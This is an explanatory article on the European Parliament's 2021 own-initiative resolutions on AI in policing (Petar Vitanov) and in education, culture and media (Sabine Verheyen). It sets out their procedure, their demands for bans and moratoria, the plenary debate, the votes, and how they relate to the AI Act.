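# The 2021 European Parliament reports on AI in policing and education by Petar Vitanov and Sabine Verheyen

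## The two rapporteurs and what their reports could do

In 2021 the European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected chamber, adopted two resolutions on artificial intelligence. One concerned police and criminal courts and called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, which is the monitoring of people in public places by their faces or other bodily features, without individual suspicion. The other concerned education, culture and the audiovisual sector. Neither resolution was a law. Both began as own-initiative reports, which Parliament writes without a legislative proposal. For each report, a committee appointed a member, called the rapporteur, to draft it and steer it to a vote. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, was the rapporteur on policing, and Sabine Verheyen, a German Christian Democrat, was the rapporteur on education and culture.

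In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed what became the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their level of risk. Some of what members asked for in the two resolutions is now in the Act in some form. Whether the resolutions helped put it there depends a good deal on what an own-initiative report can do and on the order of events.

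### Petar Vitanov

Vitanov spent two years in Bulgaria's National Assembly before he won a seat in the European Parliament in 2019. There he joined the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, and led its Bulgarian delegation. The committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) made him rapporteur, although policing was not his main field. According to CERRE's *Petar Vitanov*, a short biography from a Brussels think tank, he coordinated his group's work on the transport committee, was a full member of the environment committee and was only a substitute on LIBE.

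Vitanov later worked on the AI Act as the S&D's shadow rapporteur in LIBE, following the file for his group and negotiating its wording. In 2025, when he was no longer an MEP, he still used that title to sign *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), a protest to the Commission about a draft code of practice for providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The draft let those companies choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The signatories, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and the member states, wrote that "this was never the intention" of the deal.

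Vitanov did not stand again in 2024 and left the European Parliament that July. The Bulgarian Socialist Party had expelled him in 2023 in a quarrel over its leader, and readmitted him the next year after she resigned. In 2026 he campaigned instead for Progressive Bulgaria, the coalition led by former president Rumen Radev. He has sat in the National Assembly since 30 April 2026 and chairs the coalition's parliamentary group. In August, as chair, he promised firm support for the cabinet's programme, as Cross.bg's *Петър Витанов* (2026) reported.

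### Sabine Verheyen

Verheyen belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament. From 2019 to 2024 she chaired CULT, the committee on culture and education, and she wrote her AI report for that committee. The report's mixture of schools, museums and video platforms reflects CULT's remit. The European Parliament's *CULT Activity Report 2019-2024* (2024) lists that remit as culture, education, audiovisual policy, youth, sport and media. In her foreword to that document, Verheyen counted own-initiative reports, hearings and workshops among the ways the committee had "shaped the policy agenda", and listed its legislation separately.

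On 16 July 2024 the newly elected Parliament made Verheyen one of its 14 vice-presidents. She received 604 votes from 665 valid ballots, more than any other candidate, according to Agence Europe's *‘Cordon sanitaire’ prevents ‘Patriots for Europe’ and ‘Europe of Sovereign Nations’ groups*. The European Parliament's *Sabine VERHEYEN* page lists artificial intelligence among her responsibilities as vice-president, one she shares with the Slovak liberal Martin Hojsík. The vice-presidents sit in the Bureau, which looks after Parliament's budget, staff and administration, so the role is not a legislative one. The present term runs until January 2027, when, as European Newsroom explains, the line-up may change.

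### From appointment to reply

Rule 54 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure governs own-initiative reports. Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's public records, lists it as the legal basis of Vitanov's file, and Verheyen's has the same basis. A committee needs permission to write such a report from the Conference of Presidents, which includes the leaders of the political groups. The committee then appoints a rapporteur, and the other groups name shadow rapporteurs. Verheyen had six, one from each of the other groups at the time. One of Vitanov's was Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, who also filed 18 amendments, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2020/2016(INI)*.

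The rapporteur writes a draft. Other committees with a stake in the subject may send opinions, each with its own rapporteur, draft and round of amendments. The internal market and legal affairs committees sent opinions on Vitanov's report. Both also sent opinions on Verheyen's, as did the committees on women's rights and civil liberties (LIBE). The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021) notes on its first page that LIBE was an "associated committee" under Rule 57, which gave it a stronger standing than the other three.

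At least one passage in Verheyen's resolution can be traced to another committee's opinion. In April 2020, members of the internal market committee were amending a draft opinion by Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, which included a request that the Commission cover education in its rules for high-risk AI, partly because data on pupils and students are so sensitive. Documents on Parltrack show that the resolution Parliament adopted thirteen months later contains the same request and gives the sensitivity of the data as its reason. The idea was therefore circulating well before CULT voted, and may not have started with Verheyen.

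Next, members of the lead committee file their amendments. Parltrack counts 583 on Verheyen's file and 348 on Vitanov's, including those to the opinions. One member filed 38 of the 583, listed in Parltrack's *38 Amendments of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2020/2017(INI)*. The totals are a poor guide to how much members disagreed, since Verheyen's report drew more amendments but later passed almost without opposition. The rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs usually merge overlapping amendments into compromises before the committee votes, so the report is by then partly other people's work and may contain things the rapporteur would not have chosen.

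The committee then votes on the whole text. CULT adopted Verheyen's report by roll call on 15 March 2021, according to its minutes (European Parliament, 2021). The report next goes to the plenary, where all members can accept the committee's text or change it. The plenary adopted Verheyen's report in a single vote, by 623 to 12 with 61 abstentions. Vitanov's report met more opposition. Members debated it on 4 October 2021 and voted separately on the two halves of one paragraph and on amendments to three others. The plenary rejected amendments by some EPP members to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, as Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reported. It adopted the report by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions.

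Finally, the Commission replies in writing. Its replies were SP(2021)507 to Verheyen's resolution and SP(2021)791 to Vitanov's. No further step is required. The whole process takes a year or more. For another own-initiative report on AI, 2020/2013(INI), the European Parliament announced the referral in January 2020 and voted in plenary in January 2021. Verheyen's and Vitanov's reports both took longer.

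### Opinion and law

The resulting resolution is legally a statement of opinion. Parliament can use it to put a majority on record, make requests and get an answer, but not to forbid a police force to use a camera system, amend a regulation or oblige the Commission to propose one. Nor does it bind Parliament itself, because members remain free to vote differently when a bill arrives. Some of the requests concern powers that the Commission already has. In Vitanov's resolution, for instance, Parliament asked the Commission to enforce a ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance, if necessary through infringement procedures, the legal actions it brings against member states that break EU law.

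Vitanov's and Verheyen's AI reports were both own-initiative reports, which are weaker than legislative-initiative reports. Neither kind makes law, but in a legislative-initiative report Parliament formally requests a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. CULT has used both kinds on the same issue. In 2021 it wrote an own-initiative report on the situation of artists that called for a common European framework on their working conditions. Two years later, it and the employment committee repeated that demand in a legislative-initiative report, this time specifying a directive.

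In a legislative report, the rapporteur rewrites the articles of a bill proposed by the Commission. Verheyen did this for the European Media Freedom Act, the EU's law on media services. The European Parliament's *European Media Freedom Act* (2023) summarises her committee's report, which consists of changes to the Commission's text, starting with its subject matter and scope. Parliament adopted the act in March 2024, and Cojocariu (2024) spoke with her about it that month in *Interview with Sabine Verheyen, chair of the Committee on Culture and Education*. A vote on this type of report has direct legal effect on the procedure. On 16 June 2026, for example, the plenary voted on a proposal to amend the AI Act and adopted one compromise amendment. The Commission's proposal with that amendment became Parliament's first-reading position (Council of the EU, 2026). The member states' governments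 then had to accept or reject that text, which they did not have to do with the 2021 resolutions.

### The AI Act's levels of risk and its route into law

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine practices that Article 5 prohibits, some with exceptions. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring and the live recognition of faces in public places for law enforcement. The ninth, aimed at "nudification" apps and AI-made child abuse material, was added by a later amendment and applies from December 2026. High-risk systems are legal but subject to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. They include software that scores exams and systems for remote biometric identification, which recognise people at a distance by comparing their features with a database.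 For limited-risk systems, the duties are mostly to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The lowest level is minimal or no risk. The level depends largely on the use. The same face-recognition software can be banned in one setting and subject to high-risk duties in another, so the exact wording of a demand for a "ban" matters when comparing it with the Act.

The Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council, the body of the member states' governments, have to agree on one text. Parliament gave the file jointly to its internal market committee and LIBE. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoş Tudorache, who had been a shadow on Vitanov's report. The European Parliament (2022) published their draft on 20 April of that year, and a long round of amendments followed. On 14 June 2023 the plenary adopted Parliament's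 version, which the European Parliament (2024) later printed in the Official Journal. Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated in trilogues and reached a deal in December 2023, under Spain's presidency of the Council. Parliament and the Council approved the result in 2024.

### The order of events

| Date | File | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Verheyen | Internal market committee members amend their draft opinion |
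| 14 September 2020 | Vitanov | Legal affairs committee issues its opinion |
| 9 October 2020 | Verheyen | CULT members file amendments to the draft report |
| 15 March 2021 | Verheyen | CULT adopts the report |
| 19 April 2021 | Verheyen | CULT's report goes to the plenary |
| **21 April 2021** | **AI Act** | **Commission publishes its proposal** |
| 19 May 2021 | Verheyen | Parliament adopts the resolution |
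| 13 July 2021 | Vitanov | LIBE's report goes to the plenary |
| 6 October 2021 | Vitanov | Parliament adopts the resolution |
| 20 April 2022 | AI Act | Benifei and Tudorache present their draft report |
| 14 June 2023 | AI Act | Parliament adopts its amendments |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act | The regulation enters into force |
| February 2025 | AI Act | The first eight prohibitions apply |

Parliament had not yet adopted either resolution when the Commission published its proposal. Verheyen's was closer to adoption, as CULT had voted on it five weeks earlier. Officials could therefore have read the committee's text, but they would have had very little time to alter a bill of that size. In the resolution of 19 May, four weeks after the proposal came out, members still invited the Commission to consider education in its "forthcoming" proposals on AI. If Verheyen's report influenced the Commission's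 draft at all, it was probably through the opinions and drafts of 2020. An idea shared by the report and the Commission's draft is weak evidence of that influence, because the Commission and the committees were reading much the same material.

Vitanov's resolution, by contrast, could hardly have shaped the proposal. Parts of the work on it were also public in 2020, including the legal affairs committee's opinion, which Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists with its date. But LIBE's finished report reached the plenary only in July 2021, almost three months after the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). The resolution still had two years in which to affect what Parliament and the Council did to the proposal. Some of the same people worked on both, with Tudorache as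 one of the Act's two rapporteurs and Vitanov as a shadow rapporteur. That overlap makes influence plausible but also hard to prove, since members who wanted a ban in 2021 would presumably have wanted one in 2023 even without the resolution.

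## What Vitanov's report would ban, suspend and allow

Vitanov's resolution has 36 paragraphs, and its demands vary in strength. In the adopted text, members of the European Parliament called for bans on some uses of AI, said they opposed using it to predict likely offenders, and asked for a moratorium on facial identification until stated conditions were met. They left most other uses legal but subject to heavy duties.

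| Strength | Paragraph | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6 | AI applications that could result in mass surveillance |
| Ban | 16 | AI that proposes judicial decisions |
| Permanent ban | 26 | Automated recognition of gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and similar features in public places |
| Ban | 28 | Police use of private facial recognition databases |
| Ban | 31 | Biometric processing for law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public places |
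| Ban | 32 | Mass scoring of individuals |
| Opposition | 24 | AI predictions of who is likely to commit a crime |
| Moratorium | 27 | Facial recognition that identifies people, except victims of crime |
| Permission, with limits | 5, 25 | Case-law search tools; checks of a face against an identity document |
| Duty | 20, 21 | Impact assessments before use; independent audits |

### The bans

In paragraph 6, the broadest, members pointed to a "legal requirement" to prevent mass surveillance by AI and to ban applications that "could" result in it. Vitanov's draft had "would", according to the amendments on Parltrack, so the final version also covers systems that only have the potential for mass surveillance. Members wrote that mass surveillance fails the tests of necessity and proportionality "by definition", but they never defined it. It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers a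 camera system that scans every passer-by to find matches with a list of ten suspects. Much of the quarrel over the report was about cases like this.

In the narrower paragraph 16, members insisted that a human must take every police or court decision with legal effect, and called for a ban even on AI that only proposes a judicial decision. Paragraph 15 gives a reason. People who rely on a machine's recommendation may stop judging for themselves, so requiring a judge's approval is a weak safeguard. Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists amendments in which Breyer, a German Pirate Party member and the Greens' shadow rapporteur, asked for a broader ban on AI "for the assistance of judicial systems". This would arguably have covered the case-law search tools that members praised in paragraph 5. The committee narrowed the ban to AI that proposes judicial decisions.

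Paragraph 28 concerns Clearview AI, an American company's database of more than three billion pictures. Members said the company had collected the pictures illegally from social networks and other websites. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had already advised that police use of such a service would probably breach EU rules. Members asked for a ban on all private facial recognition databases in law enforcement, and wanted governments to make police forces disclose whether they used Clearview or a similar service.

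Paragraph 31 begins with iBorderCtrl, a "smart lie-detection system" funded by the EU under its research programme Horizon 2020. Travellers answered a computer's questions over a webcam before their trip, and software analysed 38 "microgestures" in their faces. The test sites were in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Members expressed "strong concern" and "therefore" called for a ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. The "therefore" is puzzling, since a webcam interview at home is not in a public space. It appears there because the compromise combined two separate amendments, one on iBorderCtrl and one containing the ban, which Breyer had proposed in the legal affairs committee in June 2020 and again in LIBE a month later. The paragraph does not ban lie detectors. Another amendment would have banned "affect recognition", which infers feelings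 or deceit from a face, but all that remains of it is a remark in paragraph 30 that the science is contested.

In paragraph 32, Parliament supported a recommendation by the Commission's expert group on AI to ban mass scoring of individuals. Members objected in particular to public authorities rating citizens' conduct on a large scale.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), a press release, listed a ban on it among the report's demands. But in paragraph 24, members only "oppose" AI predictions meant to identify likely offenders from past behaviour, group membership, location or similar data. One amendment in LIBE had called for a ban and another had used "opposes", and the committee chose "opposes".

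The report's paragraph on predictive policing draws on at least three amendments that do not fit together well. One, which was fairly favourable to predictive policing, supplied the warning that a forecast cannot be the "sole basis for an intervention", which implies that it could be one basis among several. A few lines later, members reject predictions about people altogether. They are less clear about predictions for places, and a map of streets where burglaries are likely seems to fall outside the objection if it names nobody.

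Paragraph 24 cites American evidence from a committee trip in February 2020. Police from New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told members that they had given up predictive policing and turned to community policing, and members added that crime fell as a result. This is weak evidence, because crime rates change for many reasons. The compromise may also have garbled the account. In Breyer's amendment, the two forces had stopped for "lack of effectiveness", and audits in Chicago and Los Angeles had found "discriminatory impact and practical failure". The adopted text lists all three as reasons why New York and Cambridge stopped.

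### Three uses of facial recognition, and a headline

Members distinguished three uses of facial recognition in paragraph 25. Verification checks whether a live face matches the photo in an identity document, as at an automatic passport gate. Identification compares a photo with a database of photos to find out whose face it shows. "Detection", as the resolution uses the word, picks faces out of live camera footage and matches them against databases. The AI Act draws a similar line between live and later searches with its terms "real-time" and "post" remote biometric identification, but the resolution's terms are less exact.

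Verification could continue if the authorities dealt with its adverse effects and met data protection standards. The moratorium in paragraph 27 applies to police systems "that have the function of identification". Live detection presumably belongs there too, because it also puts names to faces, though members did not spell this out. They set four conditions for ending the suspension:

- the technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights;
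- the results are free of bias and discrimination;
- the law provides strict safeguards and democratic control;
- there is empirical evidence that the technology is necessary and proportionate.

Vitanov's draft would have suspended police facial recognition more broadly, and one condition for ending the suspension was "public trust" in the need for it. The committee instead required evidence of that need, which is harder to produce through a publicity campaign, and exempted the identification of victims. It did not say who would decide when the conditions are met.

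The permanent prohibition in paragraph 26 of Vitanov's report covers "other human features", such as gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice. "Other" here means other than the face, because in the committee's compromises of June 2021 the sentence came directly after the passage on the three uses of facial recognition, as part of the same compromise. The next compromise opened with "however" and asked for the moratorium on facial recognition, so the negotiators evidently meant to treat faces more leniently. The committee did not take up a proposed amendment to prohibit facial recognition in public space permanently, and Vitanov himself spoke of a moratorium after the plenary vote. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) put a stronger demand in its headline, and Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the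 use of facial recognition*, a law-firm blog post, reported much the same.

The headline has some basis. During the moratorium, police could not deploy facial identification anywhere, including public places, except to identify victims. Afterwards, they could use an approved system on, say, a still from a recording of a robbery. They still could not use it for mass surveillance in public, because the ban in paragraph 31 covers facial images and has no end date. *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) was more accurate because it limited the ban to facial recognition "in the form of mass surveillance".

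Taken literally, paragraph 26 also has some odd results. Once the moratorium ended, police could in some cases recognise a suspect in the street by face, but never by walk or voice. Members also did not limit the paragraph to the police, so it might cover a fingerprint reader at the door of a gym, which they probably did not intend.

### What police could still use

Members acknowledged in paragraph 5 that some AI already helps police and courts, citing better case-law searches as an example. In the recitals, the introductory clauses before the numbered paragraphs, they listed money laundering, terrorist financing, child abuse and cybercrime among the crimes AI could help fight. None of the bans covers software that sorts bank transfers or seized files, unless it amounts to mass surveillance.

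The report would also set conditions on the use of such software. Paragraph 20 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before police or courts deploy any AI system. The assessment must define safeguards, involve civil society and, as far as possible, be made public before deployment. Paragraph 21 adds that an independent authority must regularly audit systems that could significantly affect people's lives and that the results must appear in public registers. Under paragraph 17, police could buy only tools whose workings they and outside auditors can inspect, so vendors could not keep their algorithms secret. Paragraph 33 calls on authorities to disclose their systems' rates of false positives and false negatives.

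In paragraph 30, members wrote that biometric identification by police should always count as "high risk" and meet additional requirements. This is hard to reconcile with a moratorium, because such requirements make sense only for a technology in use. The most likely reading is that they would apply to the exempted search for victims, and to all other police uses once the moratorium ended.

### Vitanov's argument and the replies

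In the debate of 4 October 2021, recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021), Vitanov said that AI is a tool and should serve people's well-being. He gave three reasons why some police uses do not, and concluded that the law should ban applications incompatible with fundamental rights.

Vitanov's first reason was error and bias. He said that biased results were a known fact rather than a risk, and cited data from campaign groups, LIBE's trip to the United States and the UN's human rights chief. People had lost social benefits and been wrongfully arrested because of faulty systems, he said, and the victims were "always the poor, the immigrants, the coloured or the Eastern Europeans". He added that good intentions do not fix a flawed tool, so a democracy has no more right to use it than a dictatorship.

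A sentence in recital M, which came from one of Breyer's amendments, states that even with a low rate of false positives, false alerts can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a wanted list. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of the people who are not on the list and correctly flags 90% of those who are, it produces about 100 false alerts and 9 correct ones.

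- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

The system wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, yet roughly eleven of every twelve alerts are wrong because so few people in the crowd are wanted. With only one wanted person among the 100,000, about 99% of alerts would be false. Greens/EFA may have meant this share of false alerts when it wrote of "error rates of up to 99%", since it would be absurd for a system to misjudge 99% of passers-by.

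Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, responded to concerns about error by saying that AI technologies were ten times as accurate as the alternatives and that experts must confirm every match before police act. She did not say how the accuracy had been measured. In the invented example, a tenfold cut in false alarms would leave 10 false alerts and 9 true ones, which is a great improvement, but most alerts would still be false. Expert checks would catch some of the remaining false alerts, but how many depends on whether the experts are willing to overrule the system, which members doubted in paragraph 15.

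Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak conservative, made what is probably the best objection to this part of the case. He agreed that algorithms make mistakes, but said that people do too, and that we should compare the two honestly and choose the better. His example was New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention, which he said had made the system fairer and more efficient. Nobody in the debate responded to that example. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green, had called it a dangerous myth that a calculation is more ethical than a human, and Miroslav Radačovský, a Slovak member and former judge, argued that guilt and punishment are always individual questions. Neither remark shows that judges do better without software. If a comparison favoured the software, Vitanov's first reason would be much weaker in that case, and the ban in paragraph 16 would have to rest on the principle that a human should judge.

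Vitanov's second reason was the loss of anonymity. Anonymity gives people in a crowd some protection. If a camera could recognise each of them, he argued, some would stay away from peaceful strikes and demonstrations. Better accuracy does not weaken this argument and may strengthen it, since a perfect system would leave no one anonymous. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, likewise told members that the question was not only one of "getting the technology good enough".

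Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian who spoke for the EPP, wanted to let police use facial recognition in public spaces, provided that fundamental rights were guaranteed and there was no room for bias. He said lawmakers should not ban the tool but judge each use by whether it is necessary and proportionate, where and how long it runs, who oversees it and, where needed, who authorised it beforehand. Such limits partly address the worry about anonymity, because a camera that runs for two hours at one station after a kidnapping exposes far fewer people than a permanent network. Cornelia Ernst of the Left group replied that facial recognition becomes mass surveillance once it is accepted as standard, and that it automatically turns citizens into suspects. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, feared that corrupt politicians would use it against journalists. Both were objecting mainly to the assumption that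 governments would keep to Vandenkendelaere's conditions.

The third reason was the presumption of innocence. Vitanov said that systems that predict crime or score people's risk treat people as criminals before they have done anything. In paragraph 24, members also complained that predictions about individuals are unreliable. Better predictions would weaken that complaint but not the objection in principle, because even a correct forecast concerns a crime that nobody has yet committed.

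Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, counted forecasts of criminal activity among the ways AI could help the EU's 1.5 million police officers. He warned against a situation in which criminals profit from AI and the police cannot use it. His point has some force for forecasts about places, but it is a weak defence of predictions about people, since Vitanov never denied that they might be useful. Johansson added that AI is not allowed to decide to arrest anyone or break into a home. But suspicion has consequences before an arrest, and Vitanov ended by asking members to picture a single mother in a poor neighbourhood whose children count as potential criminals "only because the AI says so".

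Johansson also described what police would lose. After gunmen shot the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries in 2021, police used a camera system and a fragment of a number plate to catch the suspects within an hour. In one German state, officers had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in child abuse cases, which would take one person more than 2,000 years to view. Both examples are good arguments for AI in policing, but they are weak objections to this report because number-plate recognition does not identify faces and members had exempted the identification of victims from the moratorium. The French liberal Fabienne Keller raised a stronger objection. She said facial recognition had helped investigators find suspects after the Paris attacks of November 2015, a use the moratorium would have suspended.

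### The votes

LIBE adopted the report on 29 June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities* reported. Before the plenary vote, EPP members tabled amendments to paragraphs 24 (on prediction), 27 (on the moratorium) and 31 (on mass surveillance). Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish EPP member, said they would replace absolute bans with safeguards such as prior authorisation by a judge. *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2021), a letter to members from critics, said the amendments would remove the call for a ban and allow live facial recognition in public. Fair Trials, a group that campaigns on criminal justice, thought they would also weaken the stand against predictive systems.

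Vitanov asked members to vote against the amendments, although the record has him urging them "not to reject" the amendments, evidently a slip. The plenary rejected all three. Breyer reports in *Historic moment* that the amendment to paragraph 31 received 259 votes in favour and 403 against, with 30 abstentions. Paragraph 26, which contains the permanent prohibition, had no separate roll-call vote.

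The final vote was 377 to 248, a margin of 129, not the 71 that Rogal gave. According to Rogal, all but seven EPP members voted against, while the Socialists, the liberals of Renew Europe and the Greens all voted in favour. Maite Pagazaurtundúa, a Spanish liberal, had nevertheless told the plenary that she had doubts about the moratorium. Of the 403 members who had voted to keep the ban in paragraph 31, at least 26 did not vote for the report as a whole.

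## What Verheyen's report asked for in education, culture and media

Parliament adopted Verheyen's report with only 12 votes against, four and a half months before the close vote on Vitanov's. Her report is much longer, at 96 paragraphs, and much milder. In it, members asked the Commission and the member states to fund, study and encourage many things and to ban very few.

### Assisting a teacher and deciding about a pupil

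On the eve of the plenary vote, Verheyen called AI "a good servant but a bad master". Her example, in the EPP Group's *Regulated Artificial Intelligence is the future of education and culture* (2021), was software that assesses children's learning difficulties. She thought it could greatly help those children if a qualified teacher always oversaw it.

The remark depends on a distinction that members used in the resolution without defining it. AI assists a teacher if it supplies information, such as a warning or a suggested mark, that the teacher weighs against what else they know before anything happens to the pupil. AI decides about a pupil if its output takes effect automatically, or if the person who approves it has no real chance of reaching a different result.

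Members came closest to making this a rule in paragraph 43. People must always be able to control and correct a system's decisions, and teachers must supervise any AI that interacts with their pupils. AI must not make a final decision that could affect educational opportunities "without full human supervision". Members also restated the right to human intervention and an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In paragraph 17 they added a right of appeal against automated decisions by public authorities.

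Paragraph 43 names only one decision, a student's final evaluation. In *European Parliament*, a legal note, Cabrera Blázquez (2021) wrote that teachers must be able to correct AI decisions on "student selection and evaluation", but members did not mention selection. In its opinion to CULT, LIBE had warned that admissions tools could discriminate and called for quick correction, but CULT left that sentence out. Admissions presumably still count as "educational opportunities".

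Software that flags a possible learning difficulty fits Verheyen's idea of AI as a servant fairly well, and members welcomed such tools in paragraph 47. If a program suspects dyslexia, the teacher can listen to the child read and perhaps arrange a specialist's assessment, so a false alarm takes some time and causes some worry. Missed cases are harder to deal with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 pupils have a difficulty, and the program flags 8 of them and 12 others. The teacher can check these 20 children and correct the 12 mistakes, but gets no warning about the 2 missed children and, if busy, may assume that they are fine. Oversight therefore has to include the 80 pupils whom the program did not flag.

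Software that ranks applicants for admission is a harder case. Suppose that 5,000 people apply for 200 places, and an admissions officer reads only the 400 files at the top of the program's list. A human makes the final decision, but the program has in effect rejected 4,600 people. Whether this satisfies paragraph 43 depends on the meaning of "full". Requiring the officer to read every file would mean the program saves little work, but accepting a signature alone would make the safeguard nearly worthless. Correction is also harder than in the classroom, because the officer has probably never met the applicants and the number of places is fixed, so moving one applicant up pushes another down.

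The distinction between proposing a decision and making one is useful but hard to turn into law, because it depends on how much time and knowledge the human has, and a developer can't know that when selling the program. Verheyen's resolution allows a program to propose a mark, but in policing, Parliament later asked for a ban even on AI that only proposes a judicial decision.

### Which educational systems are high-risk

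A law could avoid some of this difficulty by listing the uses that need special care. Members did not provide a list, and they took three different positions on education as a whole. In recital R they wrote that AI in education "should be classified as high risk". In paragraph 12 they asked the Commission to include education in its rules for high-risk AI. In paragraph 42 they asked it only to assess the risks to find out whether educational applications belonged under those rules.

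The other committees had disagreed about this too. The women's rights committee wanted to include education without any limit, and CULT copied its request into paragraph 12. The internal market committee's draft had started from the same position, but the committee settled on "certain" applications, such as those involving certification or sensitive personal data. LIBE wanted to cover only "areas posing significant risks". Olivier Chastel, a Belgian liberal, had proposed that limit in an amendment listed in Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Olivier CHASTEL related to 2020/2017(INI)*.

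The narrower versions seem better because paragraph 12, taken literally, would put timetabling software under the same duties as software that marks final exams. Members replied, in effect, that education serves the public good and that data on pupils are very sensitive. That is a good reason to protect the data, but a weaker reason to treat every program alike.

### Pupils' data and faces

In paragraph 33, members called individualised education the "real objective" of AI in schools. In her explanatory statement, published with the report, Verheyen wrote that personalised teaching needs large amounts of personal data, and she thought a lack of access to it would probably hold AI back. She also wanted the data to be handled safely and transparently.

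In paragraph 44, which is stricter, members said that the law allows the processing of minors' data only if the data are completely anonymous or if there is consent or parental authorisation. Anonymous data are of little use for adapting lessons to a particular child, so in practice schools would need consent. Members also summarised the GDPR too narrowly, because it lets public bodies process some personal data for their public tasks. The passage came from LIBE's opinion.

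Members also worried about the companies that hold the data. A few private firms dominate the market for educational technology, and members wanted competition authorities to scrutinise them. In paragraph 46, they said that technologies in public education should be open source. The internal market committee had written "where possible", but CULT dropped those words.

In paragraph 45, members recommended banning automated biometric identification, such as facial recognition "for educational and cultural purposes", in schools and on cultural premises "unless its use is allowed by law". The recommendation came from LIBE's opinion, for which Ondřej Kovařík, a Czech liberal, was rapporteur. CULT made only minor wording changes, such as "allowed in law" to "allowed by law".

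The exception removes much of the ban's force, because a national parliament could provide the legal basis a head teacher would need to install face recognition. The GDPR already permits some biometric identification with explicit consent, and if that counts as "allowed by law", paragraph 45 adds very little. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a camera at the school gate, since keeping out intruders is not really an educational purpose. The legal affairs committee would have allowed recognition software for educational purposes but never for monitoring access to the building, a distinction CULT did not adopt.

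### Teachers and equipment

The supervision Verheyen wanted requires teachers who understand the software. According to her explanatory statement, fewer than 40% of teachers in the EU had taken courses during their initial training on using digital technology in the classroom. In paragraph 36, members asked for digital teaching to be part of every teacher's training, with further training throughout their careers. In paragraph 30, they urged governments to buy digital equipment for schools with EU funds, and Verheyen wanted national money used for this too.

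One amendment in the internal market committee had warned against a "sterile use of AI" that would weaken the bonds between pupils and teachers. CULT responded in paragraph 34 that AI must not replace teachers or come at the expense of in-person education. Education ministers returned to the subject on 11 May 2026, when they approved the Council of the EU's *Schlussfolgerungen des Rates zu Lehrkräften im Zeitalter der künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)* (2026), conclusions on teachers in the age of AI.

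### Recommendations and biased data

Members mostly saw opportunities in AI for museums and archives, such as 3D models of threatened sites and customs checks for stolen artefacts. They were more critical of video and music platforms. Verheyen argued that the platforms' criteria for recommending works were neither transparent nor open to audit, and probably served the platforms' profits. As a result, the platforms might never recommend works in smaller languages. After the committee vote, she said that Europe's multilingualism and cultural diversity must also be visible online, ActuIA reported.

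In paragraph 77, members said that platforms should not limit their suggestions to the most popular works or design them to maximise profit. They wanted recommendation algorithms to be explainable "where possible" and users to be able to opt out of personalised services. Video-on-demand services already had a duty to give European works a prominent place, and in paragraph 80 members feared that recommendation algorithms would undermine it. They called for indicators of cultural diversity, including for music streaming, but did not say what the indicators should measure.

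Verheyen wanted both choice and diversity, which can conflict. A viewer who turns off personal recommendations may get a list of the most popular titles, which is what members were complaining about. LIBE had asked for an option to see content in a "neutral order", but CULT left it out. A neutral order would not necessarily have favoured European films.

Members also wrote in paragraph 7 that the data used to train AI can reflect existing discrimination in society, so developers should use data as broad as possible and review the outputs for stereotypes. These are sensible requests, though broader data will not help if the records contain unfair decisions. Members were less realistic in paragraph 4, where they said that algorithms should have "no built-in bias", but in paragraph 7 they spoke only of reducing it.

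The resolution's firmest ban is in paragraph 18, where members asked the Commission to prohibit behavioural advertising that follows people across platforms. This demand, which has little to do with schools or museums, also came from LIBE.

### Copyright and deepfakes

EU copyright protects works that express their author's free and creative choices, so a picture that a program makes with little human input may have no protection. Members stressed the importance of the author's personality in paragraph 70, but in paragraph 71 they wanted the EU to consider protecting "AI-generated technical and artistic creations" to encourage them. Both passages came from the legal affairs committee. The resolution did not include an amendment in the internal market committee about the risk that such works could distort prices and reduce the pay of human creators, but members asked the Commission in paragraph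 73 to examine the fair remuneration of authors.

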